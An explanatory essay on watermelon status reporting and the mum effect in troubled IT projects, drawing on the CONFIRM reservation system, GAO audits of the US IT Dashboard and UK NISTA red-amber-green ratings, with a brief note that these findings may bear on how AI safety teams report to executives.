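# Watermelon status reporting and the mum effect: what research on troubled IT projects found, and what carries over to AI safety teams

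## What are watermelon reporting and the mum effect?

Watermelon reporting means rating a project green, or at worst amber, while people close to it know that it is failing. The name refers to the fruit, which is green outside and red inside. One of the main explanations for it is the mum effect, which is people's greater reluctance to pass on bad news than good news. Researchers have studied the two together mainly in large information technology (IT) projects, where executives sometimes learn of a failure long after the people doing the work do.

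A standard case in this literature is CONFIRM, a travel reservation system. In 1988 Hilton, Marriott and Budget Rent-a-Car joined with AMR, the parent company of American Airlines, to build a single system for booking flights, hotel rooms and rental cars. An AMR subsidiary, AMRIS, was to develop it for $55.7 million and finish in June 1992. The partners gave up in July 1992, after spending $125 million.

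People inside the project knew much earlier that it was in trouble. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT course, recounts the chronology from a 1994 article by Effy Oz. In February 1990 the project was one quarter behind schedule. That spring, employees estimated that the system would not be ready in time, and their superiors told them to change their dates back to match the original calendar. By October the project was a full year behind. A new plan in February 1991 raised the cost to $92 million and postponed the full set of features until March 1993. Staff were then told to make their timetables fit the schedule or lose their jobs. A consultant reviewed the project that summer, but management found his conclusion too negative, suppressed the review and dismissed him. At the end of April 1992, two months before the original deadline,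 the developers still needed another 15 to 18 months. Saltzer uses these episodes as examples of the "bad-news diode", named after the electronic component that passes current in only one direction.

The claims about who misled whom are still only allegations. AMRIS's chairman wrote to the partners that managers on the project had apparently concealed important technical and performance problems on purpose. AMR, however, sued the partners, alleging that they had made integration impossible by supplying only company-specific data, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AMR Sues Network Partners* (1992). Marriott filed its own suit against AMR in Maryland the same month, which Oz's article, *When professional standards are lax*, lists among its sources. AMR settled with all three partners in January 1994, before any court had ruled on which account was true.

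Saltzer also doubts that honesty would have saved CONFIRM, because he thinks the choice of technology probably doomed it from the start and the concealment only delayed when everybody noticed. This seems right, and it limits what to expect from candid reporting. A truthful report in October 1990 would not have produced a working system, but it might have saved the partners some of what they spent over the next 21 months.

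### Status reports and their colours

A status report is a regular account of how a project is doing against its plan, given to the people who control the project. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) notes that reporters typically compare actual with planned status on budget, schedule, functionality and quality, in speech or in writing. Team members report to a project manager, who condenses their reports for a more senior manager. That manager may condense them again for the project executive, the senior person who controls the project.

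That executive usually has many other projects to watch and cannot look closely at each. *Watermelon Projects* (2014), an article for project managers, says this is why leaders use traffic-light ratings, which quickly show them where to spend their time. The rating, known as RAG, is a single red, amber (or yellow) or green label that sums up a project's status.

Broadly, green means the project is on course, amber means it has problems, and red means it is in serious trouble, but the exact meanings vary between organisations. In the UK government's ratings of major projects, the colour is a forecast. According to *From transparency to transformation*, by APM, the professional body for project managers, green means successful delivery is highly likely, amber means it is achievable but significant issues need active management, and red means the project is undeliverable without changes to scope,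 approach or resources. The US state government that Keil and colleagues studied used colours to show who had to act. Green meant "routine", yellow meant the agency running the project should attend to it, and red meant the state's IT oversight board should. At Microsoft, according to the company blog post *There's No Room For Watermelons*, green meant on track, red meant there were concerns and issues, and yellow covered anything in between.

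Who picks the colour also matters. Microsoft's teams reported their own colours, while the state oversight board made its own assessment every month. In the UK, NISTA, the body that oversees major government projects, asks independent review teams to judge whether a project will succeed, even when the evidence is unclear. Such a rating is a professional opinion, and an honest reviewer can still be wrong.

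Green is also not the normal rating for a difficult project. Of the 189 projects in the UK government's portfolio for 2025–26, NISTA counted 29 green, 109 amber and 34 red; the other 17 were exempt from rating. NISTA regards red as a sign that significant issues need urgent attention, as BCIS reported in *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track*, rather than as a verdict of failure. Where managers read red that way, a team loses little by reporting it. Watermelon reporting is a problem in organisations where people expect a red rating to lead to something worse.

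### Where the expressions came from

Nobody seems to know who first called a project a watermelon. The expression was in use by December 2010, when a reader commented under the Microsoft post that they had recently heard someone warn against being "green on the outside and red on the inside". The reader suggested a watermelon, a frog and an alien as things that fit the description. *Watermelon Projects*, from March 2014, says that a team member had recently introduced its author to the term but had not invented it.

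"Green shift" has a clearer history. Scott Ambler, a writer on software development, described it in *The Green Shift Anti-Pattern*, a July 2006 article for the newsletter of the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. He had heard the term in December 2005 from two people at JavaPolis, a conference in Belgium. He hadn't caught their names, so he asked them to write in to be credited. The trade site InfoQ nonetheless treated the phrase as Ambler's in *Is Project Status Relative?*, and people repeat his account.

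Ambler was working on a project in serious difficulty and listed its problems bluntly in his weekly report. Nothing changed, and a few weeks later he ran into the chief information officer, who congratulated him on how well the project was going. He then found that his project manager had summarised the team's complaints as "the team finds the project challenging", and that the next manager up had written that the team enjoyed the challenges it faced. The two rewrites had changed the project's status from red to yellow and then to green. A blog post of the same title that August compared the process to erosion, which wears away a rock's sharp edges first.

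Green shifting means that a status becomes more favourable at each level of management it passes through. In *Project Status Reports*, a later version of the article, Ambler says he believes it causes many project failures, but he gives no figures. His anecdote shows that several people can produce a watermelon together. Each of the two managers altered the message a little, and perhaps neither would have been willing to turn red into green in one step. "Watermelon" describes a rating at one moment, which a project manager can produce alone, while "green shift" describes how a message changes on its way up, and that change may stop at amber.

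### Four failures with one name

People use "watermelon" for almost any project that turns out worse than its rating. *Is your Project a Watermelon Project or a Kiwi Fruit?* (Walton, 2021), a post on a software vendor's blog, gives three causes: a culture that discourages red ratings, subjective ratings, and deliberate hiding. *Define your status markers*, by the software company Atlassian, calls watermelon reporting a contagious form of fake news, which more or less assumes that somebody is lying. But an executive who discovers that a green project is red has learned only that accurate information didn't reach her, which could have happened in four different ways.

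A project manager can report green in good faith and be wrong because, as Keil and colleagues point out, assessing the true state of an IT project takes expertise and a good deal of subjective judgement. This is called status error. A recent example is the programme that National Savings & Investments (NS&I), the UK's state-owned savings organisation, began in 2020 to modernise its operations. *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, found that after five years the programme still had no agreed, integrated plan, and that NS&I's witnesses could not say how much had been spent to date. Without a plan to measure progress against, even honest staff could not have reported the programme's status accurately.

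A report can also mislead because of reporting bias, a deliberate difference between the status the reporter perceives and the one he reports. Ambler's project manager, who chose yellow to play it safe, is an example. A report can be biased without containing a false statement. The Microsoft post describes a test team that showed green for the share of its tests that ran automatically. The arithmetic was presumably correct, but the team had left out the tests that people would always have to run by hand. The post's author thought such teams were afraid of looking incompetent, but had never seen a red rating hurt anyone's performance review. CONFIRM's staff had more reason to be afraid, because they were threatened with dismissal. Bias can also be pessimistic, as when a manager reports a project as worse than he believes it is. Researchers call the combined effect of error and bias "distortion",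 and have tried to estimate each part separately.

The mum effect belongs to a different case, silence, in which somebody knows of a problem and does not mention it. The name is a pun on an acronym, which *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment on the effect, spells out as "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Keil and colleagues call the deliberate omission of relevant facts "withholding" and count it, along with misstatement, as misreporting. The person who stays silent is often not the one who writes the status report. For example, a tester may see the system fail and not bring it up, so the project manager reports green and believes it. The manager has made an honest mistake, and anyone who examined only the manager's conduct would find nothing wrong.

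Finally, decision makers may ignore or play down bad news that has reached them. This is called the deaf effect, and it can happen without watermelon reporting. NS&I's programme had a red rating in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, meaning that successful delivery appeared unachievable, so a more honest rating would have added nothing. Consultants and other parts of government had pointed out risks and recommended changes. The committee concluded that NS&I was often slow to act on the advice, and that the Treasury, its sponsor, had been too slow to realise that there was a problem. NS&I did reset the programme in 2024, so the warnings eventually had some effect.

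These failures call for different remedies. Better measurement reduces error but does little to help a manager who already knows the truth and is afraid to report it. An independent check may catch a slanted report. Protecting people who speak up should make silence less common, but it won't help if the executive ignores their warnings.

Real cases mix silence about bad news with deafness to it, and which one a person sees depends on their position. Keil and colleagues report that CONFIRM's senior management claimed to be surprised by the true state of the project and blamed employees for not disclosing it in time. In Saltzer's chronology, the employees did disclose it, in the spring of 1990, and their superiors told them to change the dates. Both accounts can be true if AMRIS's own managers heard the news but didn't pass it on to the partners, who would then have met with silence even though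 the employees had spoken up and been ignored.

### How the research arose

The social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, based on experiments unrelated to software. Information systems researchers began studying misreported project status only in the late 1990s, and by 2014 Keil and colleagues could find about fifteen studies. Some of the earliest used interviews and found that even IT auditors, whose job includes reporting trouble, sometimes hesitated to report it. In laboratory experiments, which began in 2001, researchers described a troubled project to participants and asked whether they would report the bad news. The answers show what people expect they would do, which may be a poor guide to what they do at work. Other researchers used project managers' answers to model error and bias, and from 2007 researchers used large surveys to look for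 links between misreporting, the people involved and the project's outcome.

This literature is small and close-knit. Mark Keil, Jeff Smith, Charalambos Iacovou and Ronald Thompson wrote the 2014 paper, and at least one of them co-wrote every study of IT misreporting that it describes. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between fifteen independent teams would be, since some of it may come from shared definitions and assumptions about what to look for. The overlap is no reason to distrust the results, though, and the group did vary its methods.

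The question now comes up for AI companies because their safety teams test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards and advise executives on risk. Like executives on IT projects, these executives depend on summaries of technical work that they cannot easily check, written by people whose careers they control. The IT studies did not look at AI safety teams, so whether each finding applies to them has to be argued separately.

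## How often are status reports wrong?

The exact frequency of misreporting on IT projects is unknown, as Keil and colleagues acknowledge, although researchers often write that it is common. To count misleading reports, a researcher needs to know each project's true condition and what the reporter believed it was. The true condition is hard for outsiders to establish, and they mostly have to take the reporter's word for what the reporter believed.

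The evidence consists of a probability model, one widely quoted estimate based on 56 project managers, and a series of US government audits that compared agencies' ratings of their own projects with the auditors' assessments. The audits are the most informative, although they can't show how much of the disagreement comes from deliberate misreporting.

### How error and bias combine

Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, modelled reporting in two stages. The project manager first forms a view of the project, which introduces status error, and then decides what to tell the executive, which introduces reporting bias. The executive sees only the final report.

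Errors can arise at the first stage even when nobody slants anything. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an example on the IT Dashboard, a public website that rates the government's major technology investments. The site's formula for cost ratings combined recent and older results, so a long run of good months could hide a bad one. According to GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2011), an investment at the Department of the Interior had a normal cost rating from December 2010 to March 2011, although its current cost performance in those months needed attention.

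An example with invented numbers shows how the two stages interact. Suppose a project is truly red. Its manager perceives it as red 70% of the time, as amber 25% of the time and as green 5% of the time. When he perceives red, he reports red 50% of the time, amber 40% and green 10%. When he perceives amber, he reports amber 60% of the time and green 40%. When he perceives green, he always reports green. The chances of each report are then:

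- red: 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%
- amber: (0.70 × 0.40) + (0.25 × 0.60) = 43%
- green: (0.70 × 0.10) + (0.25 × 0.40) + 0.05 = 22%

Of those 22 percentage points of green, 5 come from honest error alone, where the manager thinks the red project is green. Another 7 come from bias alone, where he knows the project is red but reports green anyway. The remaining 10 come from both, where he mistakes a red project for an amber one and then reports it as green. He knows he has slanted the report by one colour but doesn't realise it is wrong by two.

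Now suppose he reports to a second manager, who believes what he receives and has the same tendency to slant.

| | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first manager perceives | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| What the first manager reports | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| What the second manager reports | 17.5% | 39.8% | 42.7% |

Because of this green shifting, the executive is now more likely to see green than any other colour, even though each manager who believes the status is red changes it directly to green only one time in ten. A third manager with the same habits would raise the chance of green to about 60%.

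The calculation leaves out some things that would help the executive. A real second manager may visit the team and see for himself, or he may know that his subordinate rounds up and correct for it. But if he assumes every amber is really red, he will also misread the subordinate who reports amber accurately.

A related article on the model, *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, published online in 2015, covers only slanting towards a better status. It finds mainly that distortion can make reported status very different from true status, and that the size of the difference depends heavily on the level of bias. The numbers above follow the same pattern. Halving every probability of error would cut the chance of a green report from the first manager from 22% to 16%, while halving every probability of bias would cut it to 13.5%. But this result depends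 on the numbers chosen, and error would matter more with a scrupulous manager and poor measurements. An organisation therefore can't use the model to find out which of the two problems it has, and the article recommends empirical studies to estimate both.

The example also gives the chance that a red project is reported green, whereas an executive reading a green report needs the chance that the project is red. Suppose that 20 of her 100 projects are red, and that the other 80 are green and always reported green. With one manager in the chain, about 84 projects will be reported green, of which 4 or 5, or roughly 5%, are really red. With two managers, 43% of red projects would be reported green, and about 10% of green reports would be wrong. A quoted rate of misleading reports is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these two figures it is.

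### The 60% figure

The best-known estimate of bias comes from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007), which involved 56 software project managers. The paper concluded that managers bias their status reports about 60% of the time, and that the bias is about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Taken literally, this means that 40% of reports make the project look better than the manager believes it is, 20% make it look worse, and the other 40% match what the manager believes.

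Two 2014 publications by Keil and the same colleagues give different impressions of where the number came from. In a magazine article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, they wrote that "we reviewed the records" of the 56 managers, which reads as though they went through old status reports. In their journal paper, they say the estimate came from a simulation model grounded in the opinions of "a few risk experts" and the sample of 56 managers. They add that the managers answered an open-ended survey question.

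The journal paper's account is more specific and probably closer to what happened. Records alone also probably couldn't have produced the 60% figure, because comparing an old report with the project's later history might show that the manager was wrong, but not that he knew it. The figure therefore most likely depends on what managers said they had believed, or how they said they usually report. They might understate a habit that makes them look dishonest, or overstate it because striking cases are easier to remember.

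The sample is also small. If the 60% were a simple proportion of 56 randomly chosen managers, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Nothing suggests the managers were chosen at random, and the modelling adds uncertainty that this margin doesn't include.

More importantly, the 60% is the share of reports that are biased, not the share that are wrong. It includes reports from managers who make their projects look worse, and sometimes their pessimism will cancel an earlier mistake and make the report accurate. The 40% of reports without bias include some from managers who were honestly mistaken. The 40% with an optimistic bias isn't a rate of watermelon reporting either, because it also counts managers who describe a healthy project as slightly healthier than they believe.

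It's also unclear which projects the number covers. The journal paper applies it to high-risk projects, while the magazine article gives it without that restriction. The difference may matter because *Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on new systems in government agencies, found that people were more likely to bias reports on projects that were large, important or lacking in controls. If that is right, a rate measured on one mix of projects won't hold for another.

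The estimate has also come to sound firmer as people have repeated it. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*, a later publication on bad news reporting, cites the 2007 study for biased reporting "in more than 60% of the reports examined". The study's figure was "about 60%", and it came from managers rather than from an examination of reports.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that experienced managers slant reports in both directions and seem to treat some slanting as an ordinary part of reporting. It isn't a sound basis for estimating how many of an organisation's green ratings are false.

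### Why some managers make things look worse

A manager has obvious reasons to hide trouble, and may also have several less obvious reasons to exaggerate it.

One reason to overstate a risk is to get attention. In GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), an audit of how federal agencies rated their technology investments, officials at the Department of Homeland Security said that programme managers may score a risk higher to flag it for management. A manager who needs a decision or more staff may reasonably expect a moderate risk to be overlooked.

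Another is caution. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, rated one investment yellow partly because it was changing contractors and the chief information officer (CIO) knew problems could develop. Yellow was perhaps too harsh as a description of the project that month but reasonable as a forecast, so whether the rating counts as bias depends on what the colour is supposed to mean.

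Officials may also lower a project's rating because its team reports poorly. The Department of Commerce rated a weather data programme yellow, and had considered red, when GAO would have rated it green. The team had not been open enough for officials to tell whether it had reached a milestone, and it had listed only generic risks. The Department of Health and Human Services rated a Medicaid system red partly because its team had not submitted required data. In both cases officials treated missing information as a bad sign, whereas other projects can stay green because nobody has reported a problem.

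The MIT Sloan Management Review article advises executives that pessimists give the most accurate reports, because their pessimism tends to offset their mistakes in assessing the project. In the invented example above, suppose the manager never reports a better status than he perceives, but reports red half the time when he perceives amber. The truly red project then has an 82.5% chance of being reported as red, compared with 70% if he reported exactly what he perceived.

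This works because red is the bottom of the scale. Any mistake about a red project makes it look better than it is, so pessimism can only help, but pessimism also makes managers more likely to underrate green projects. An executive who follows the magazine's advice should therefore find more of her failing projects but also get more false alarms about healthy ones. If false alarms become common, she will start to discount red ratings, including accurate ones.

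### What auditors found when they rated the projects themselves

Comparing an organisation's rating with an independent one avoids relying on managers' accounts of their own honesty. GAO has made the most detailed such comparisons, using ratings from the federal IT Dashboard. Each federal agency's CIO, the official responsible for its technology, rates the risk facing each major investment from 1 to 5. The Dashboard shows the two highest risk levels as red, the middle one as yellow and the two lowest as green. These ratings are reports by whole agencies to outsiders, namely the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), Congress and the public. If a rating is too favourable, the distortion may have started anywhere between the project team and the CIO.

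GAO reported in 2012 that CIOs at six agencies rated most of their investments as low risk. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation rated no investments red between the Dashboard's launch in June 2009 and March 2012. As of August 2013, the CIOs of eight agencies rated 198 investments green, 41 yellow and 5 red. Such favourable ratings look suspicious for government IT, but the counts don't show which ratings were wrong.

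For GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2013), auditors checked 80 of the ratings against what they could learn about each investment. They judged 53 consistent with the investment's risk, 20 partially consistent and 7 inconsistent. That is a fairly good result for the agencies, since only about a third of the ratings were at all inconsistent.

The 2016 audit produced a much worse result. GAO chose investments that planned to spend at least 80% of their 2015 funding on development, which left 95 investments at 15 agencies after exclusions. It used the ratings from April 2015, the month its work began, so that agencies would not have had time to adjust them in response to the audit. GAO then assigned its own colour to each investment, based on the agency's risk register, a list of what might go wrong that scores each risk for probability and impact. The auditors combined the two scores for each risk and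 weighted the results so that a very high risk counted 27 times as much as a low one, then converted the average into a colour.

GAO saw more risk than the CIO in 60 of the 95 investments, the same risk in 22 and less in 13.

| GAO's assessment | CIO: green | CIO: yellow | CIO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Yellow | 28 | 8 | 8 | 44 |
| Red | 23 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 61 | 22 | 12 | 95 |

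Of the 36 investments that GAO considered red, the CIOs had rated 23 green. Those 23 made up 38% of the CIOs' 61 green ratings. GAO found no green investments among those the CIOs had rated red.

Some of this would happen even if both sides were honest but imprecise. If GAO gives an investment the lowest rating, the CIO can only match it or give a better one. The same applies in reverse, and GAO gave a better colour to 8 of the 12 investments that CIOs rated lowest. But random disagreement should leave the two sides with similar totals, and the CIOs gave 61 greens while GAO gave 15. Either the CIOs were systematically more favourable than GAO or the two were measuring different things.

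Old ratings clearly made the disagreement between GAO and the CIOs worse, but they don't seem to explain its direction. Forty of the CIO ratings had not been updated in April, including all 25 from the Department of Defense, which updated its ratings only twice a year. GAO's colour matched 5 of those 40, against 17 of the other 55. Using Defense's next update, from June, would have raised its matches from 4 to 10. But eight agencies had updated all their ratings in April, and GAO rated 23 of their 38 investments (61%) as riskier than the CIOs did, almost the same share as in the whole group (63%).

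Defense also used a different scale. Its guidance described its major investments as "inherently high risk," and the department rated each one relative to that baseline, so a Defense green could mean only that an investment was no riskier than usual for the department. This matters a lot for the audit's most alarming number, the 23 investments that CIOs rated green and GAO considered red, because 14 of them were Defense's. At the other agencies, CIOs gave green to 9 of the 18 investments that GAO considered red. That proportion is still high, but it comes from a small number of cases.

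In rating risk, six agencies checked whether a project had a process for managing it, for example whether its risk log was current, without considering the risks in the log. A project that was about to fail could therefore score well if it kept careful records of its risks. A seventh agency, Health and Human Services, left risk out of its ratings altogether. GAO's assessments matched only 3 of the 23 ratings from these seven agencies. In the model's terms, this is error built into the method, because an official could follow such a procedure honestly and still give a misleading rating.

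GAO's own colours are also judgements. The auditors chose the weights and cut-off points, and different choices would have given different totals. They also lowered nine of the calculated colours, seven of them to red, in light of cost and schedule data, briefings or earlier audits, and raised none. These changes were too few to affect the broad result. GAO acknowledged that CIOs may have known things the auditors didn't. Three agencies disputed its recommendations and defended their ratings as adequate. The Environmental Protection Agency argued that rating an investment yellow when GAO considered it red didn't mean it had ignored the risks. GAO accepted this, but replied that the risk might still be understated.

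The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The same auditors found in 2013 that about two thirds of ratings were consistent with the investment's risk, but in 2016 they found that less than a quarter matched the colour they had calculated. The second audit covered only investments that were mostly in development, and it required an exact match, so the two results don't show that ratings got worse in between.

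### How much of the gap is deliberate?

GAO based its assessments mainly on the agencies' own risk registers, so the 2016 audit largely compares the risk scores in an agency's register with the colour its CIO published, both of which are judgements from inside the agency. The Treasury's CIO gave a green rating to a system for handling payments after they had been issued, although 20 of the 26 risks in its register had high overall scores. Treasury officials told GAO that the investment was well run and had previously kept its risks from becoming problems. The Department of Agriculture gave a similar explanation for an investment rated green with high scores for 21 of its 44 risks. It said that funding from partner agencies was uncertain, but that the team had managed this before.

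Homeland Security rated a communications investment green although its risk register contained two risks, both high in probability and impact, that the team thought could cause the whole investment to fail. From the outside, this could be green shifting, in which reports become more favourable as they move up the organisation, or it could be a sensible correction. Officials questioned the register's scores and explained that teams may inflate them to get attention. If the officials were right, the register was too pessimistic and the CIO's rating corrected for that.

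To decide between these explanations, someone would have to follow the 60 disputed investments and see how many ran into serious trouble. GAO noted that in its past work, playing down high risk scores had often led to overruns or failed projects, which gives its side some support. But the 2016 comparison covers only two opinions formed in the spring of 2015, not what happened to the investments afterwards.

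The one piece of more direct evidence that agencies slanted their ratings is GAO's 2012 finding that Defense's ratings took into account factors other than an investment's risk, such as how likely OMB was to review it. A rating that depends on the chance of review is biased in the model's sense, whatever the official believes about the project. Defense has since rated some of its investments red.

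The incentive to inflate ratings may have grown after a December 2014 law made high-risk ratings more consequential. According to GAO, the law requires OMB and the agency to jointly review an investment rated high risk for four consecutive quarters. A commentary in MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, claims that OMB must then also cut off the investment's development money. The commentary calls this a "perverse incentive" to inflate ratings and predicts that the inflation will continue. This account of motives is plausible, but it is a guess that has not been tested by measurement.

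Ratings also can't reveal problems in projects that are no longer rated. GAO found that the Department of Energy had reclassified several supercomputer investments from IT to facilities, and that Commerce had reclassified its satellite ground systems. Both groups disappeared from the Dashboard, although GAO considered them clearly IT. Neither department agreed to put them back. GAO didn't claim that the departments had reclassified the investments to avoid bad ratings, but any calculation of how often the Dashboard was wrong would have missed them.

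GAO ended the 2016 audit with 25 recommendations, mostly that CIOs should consider the risks a project actually faces and update their ratings on time. These are fairly simple remedies for error. Agencies had fully implemented 14 of the 25 by December 2018, according to GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*.

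## Does the red-amber-green convention itself hide trouble?

The red-amber-green convention can hide trouble even when everyone is honest. A colour leaves out most of what the person choosing it knows, and the rules for combining colours or revising plans can make failing work look green. How much a rating hides depends largely on how the organisation defines its colours and what happens to a project that turns red.

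### How a project gets its colour

Project managers often choose the colour themselves. *Use color coding to quickly show overall project health* (Mochal, 2007) describes how each manager picks a colour and a central office compiles a report with one line per project. Mochal asks managers to explain a yellow or red rating but not a green one, so the rating most likely to conceal trouble has no explanation attached.

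Some organisations use numerical thresholds instead. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2008), the US government expected agencies to meet, on average, 90% of the cost, schedule and performance goals for major purchases. The law required agency heads to review any purchases that fell short. A company could draw the line between green and amber the same way.

Setting the colour by a numeric threshold rules out some wishful thinking. The Association for Project Management's *False reporting is like art*, by a project manager with over 35 years' experience, describes a team whose schedule performance index stays at 0.7 for three reporting periods while its manager still promises to finish on time. An index of 0.7 means the team has done only 70% of the work it planned to do by that date, so a formula would flag the project despite the manager's promise. But a formula can still give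 the wrong colour if its inputs are wrong. A writer for PMTips, a site for project managers, describes a team member who reports being half finished at the halfway point and turns out to be about 30% finished at the deadline. A formula using that halfway report would have rated the work green.

Outside reviewers can also choose the colour. NISTA's review teams consider a project's schedule, costs, staffing and governance, among other things, but the *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report* tells them that the rating "is not a calculation". They must judge the project as they found it, without credit for improvements they are about to recommend.

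For the ratings that the UK government publishes, each project's senior responsible owner, the official accountable for it, submits a colour every quarter. NISTA substitutes its own only if it has reviewed or actively supported the project in the past six months. Australia relies more on outsiders. According to the Australian Government's *Key figures*, 88.3% of its larger digital projects had an independent rating in 2026, and the rest rated themselves.

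### One project, two colours

Definitions of the colours differ enough to change a project's rating.

| | Green | Amber or yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochal | On track and in control | Every other project | Will not meet its commitments on cost, schedule or scope |
| NISTA, whole project | Success highly likely, no major issues outstanding | Success feasible, with significant issues that look resolvable | Success appears unachievable |
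| NISTA, schedule only | On or ahead of schedule | Behind, with realistic plans to recover | Behind and likely to finish late |

Suppose a payroll system is due to go live in a year. Testing is three weeks behind, but the team has a realistic plan to catch up, and nobody expects the final date to move. Mochal would call this yellow, because the project isn't fully on track. It would be amber on NISTA's schedule indicator. But NISTA's reviewers could reasonably rate the whole project green, since success is still highly likely and a recoverable three-week delay isn't a major issue.

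Neither answer is wrong, because NISTA's overall colour is a forecast and Mochal's isn't. An executive used to one system would misread reports from the other. She might also not expect that NISTA's reviewers can rate a project green while recommending something it must do immediately.

### Vague definitions

Many teams have no written definitions of the colours. The PMTips writer once asked his team which colours to put in a fortnightly report, and one member replied, "Green is a relative color. Which shade of green would you like?" He also remembers a meeting in which a project manager showed green for every aspect of a project. The writer, who ran the test department, and a colleague who ran development both knew that the specifications and the software were late.

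He concludes that coloured circles convey little. A written definition would probably have settled the argument about shades of green, but I doubt it would have changed the meeting, because the specifications would still have been late.

People don't always follow written definitions either. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which ran the UK ratings before NISTA, found that some of its own reviewers had chosen colours for reasons outside the official definitions.

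### Three colours for a continuous quantity

Three colours divide a project's chance of success into wide bands. Suppose green means at least an 80% chance and red means less than 30%. A project whose chances fall from 75% to 35% over a year will stay amber throughout. Another that slips from 81% to 79% will change colour, so executives who watch for changes will look at the second project and miss the first.

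More colours would reduce this problem, and until 2021 the UK government used five. The *Project Assurance Reviews Delivery Confidence Guide for Review Teams*, the earlier official guide, added amber/green and amber/red to the main three. Amber/green meant that success was probable but the project needed constant attention. Amber/red meant that success was in doubt, with major risks in several key areas, and urgent action was needed.

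In April 2021 the authority dropped both intermediate colours from its reviews. It kept almost the same wording for the other three, so reviewers had to rate a project whose success was "in doubt" as either feasible with resolvable problems or unachievable.

The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Stage Gate Assessments*, a bulletin for reviewers, lists the expected advantages of three rating levels: a clearer picture of a project's condition, sharper distinctions between ratings, better data and better decisions. A red rating would also lead automatically to follow-up. The claim about clarity still includes the words "when applied correctly", which look like a drafter's note. The authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021 to 22* (2022) adds that the change made high-risk projects easier to identify, so the authority could concentrate its help on them.

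Reviewers and owners used red more often after the scale changed. In the last year of five colours, 7 of the portfolio's 184 projects were red, 44 were amber/red and 84 were amber (Baldwin, 2021, *IPA annual report highlights the need to move to green*, a blog post for the Association for Project Management). In March 2022, 27 of 235 projects were red, the most in ten years. The authority attributed the increase mostly to the new scale.

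But many doubtful projects probably became amber. Red and amber/red together had covered 28% of the portfolio, and red alone now covered 11%. If 28% of the larger portfolio was still in doubt, about 65 projects were, and 38 of them would have been amber. This estimate is rough because 76 projects had joined and 25 had left.

| End of March | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 72% | 11% |
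| 2025 | 14% | 63% | 15% |
| 2026 | 15% | 58% | 18% |

The remaining projects had none of the three colours. NISTA attributes the latest share of reds to projects joining and leaving the portfolio, not to a significant decline in performance. Red projects make up a larger share of the portfolio by cost than by number. They account for £244 billion, or 26%, of its £924.2 billion whole-life cost, according to figures in Highways Magazine's *NISTA govt major projects rated unachievable*. NISTA cut the portfolio to about 80 projects in April 2026, so next year's distribution won't be comparable.

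### Amber as a safe middle

Amber suits a manager who can't defend green but doesn't want the consequences of red. Mochal defines yellow, his term for amber, as everything that is neither green nor red, and acknowledges that this could make a high percentage of projects yellow.

The UK's many amber ratings fit this suspicion, but they also fit the innocent explanation that large government projects usually have serious but fixable problems. We can't tell from the distribution of ratings which explanation is right. Amber also isn't entirely comfortable in the UK, because a project that gets it at a review can proceed only with conditions, and must report back to NISTA and the Treasury on each of them by an agreed date.

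One way to stop people from choosing amber to avoid a firm judgement is to remove it. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), which checks the evidence behind proposed UK regulations, has only two formal ratings, green for "fit for purpose" and red for "not fit for purpose". Green still allows for minor issues, so some borderline cases presumably end up there. A two-rating scale also suits a finished document better than a project whose condition changes every month.

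Australia has kept a finer scale and usually rates its digital projects on five points from High to Low, according to the Australian Government's *Making the performance of digital projects more transparent*. NISTA has kept three colours but now uses an AI tool to flag projects at risk of turning red, and says the tool has already helped with forecasting. If the tool works, it will restore some of the distinction the UK lost when it abolished the amber/red rating.

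### Red as a request for help, and a cost

A person who reports red is asking someone senior to intervene, and may be worse off when they do. The Association for Project Management article lists what managers fear: a sponsor who shouts or sacks people, extra reports to write, and being "reviewed to death" when they want to get on with fixing the problem. Even when the sponsor stays calm, the extra reports and reviews take time away from the fix.

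In the UK, a red rating from a review goes to the department's accounting officer, who answers for its spending, and to officials at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. NISTA's reviewers advise the project not to enter its next phase until it has dealt with the major issues, and they schedule another review within 12 weeks.

These consequences have influenced managers and even outside reviewers, who had less to lose from a red than the project's own staff. In its bulletin, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority acknowledged examples of reviewers who had considered whether a red might harm the project, or had given too much weight to the colour its owner preferred. It didn't count them, so we don't know how common the problem is, but this is better evidence than a practitioner's anecdote because the authority was admitting a fault in its own system.

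The Infrastructure and Projects Authority also tried to make red ratings more useful through "Response to Red", a process it led jointly with the Treasury. In 2021–22 its reviewers gave 30 red ratings to 28 projects. The authority reported that 19 of those projects had a follow-up review within the year, and 17 of them improved to amber or green. The two that stayed red went to a "case conference", where their leaders met to decide what to change.

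Seventeen out of nineteen is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the support worked. The authority had no comparison group, and some projects would have recovered anyway. Others may have moved out of red by agreeing an easier plan.

### Re-baselining

Re-baselining means resetting the official dates or budget that a project is measured against. NISTA's reviewers rate a project against its most recent formally approved plan, so approving a new plan can change the colour without any progress on the work. Suppose a system is due in June but the team now expects to finish in December, so the project is red. If the board approves a new deadline of January, the project is a month ahead of schedule and can be green the next day.

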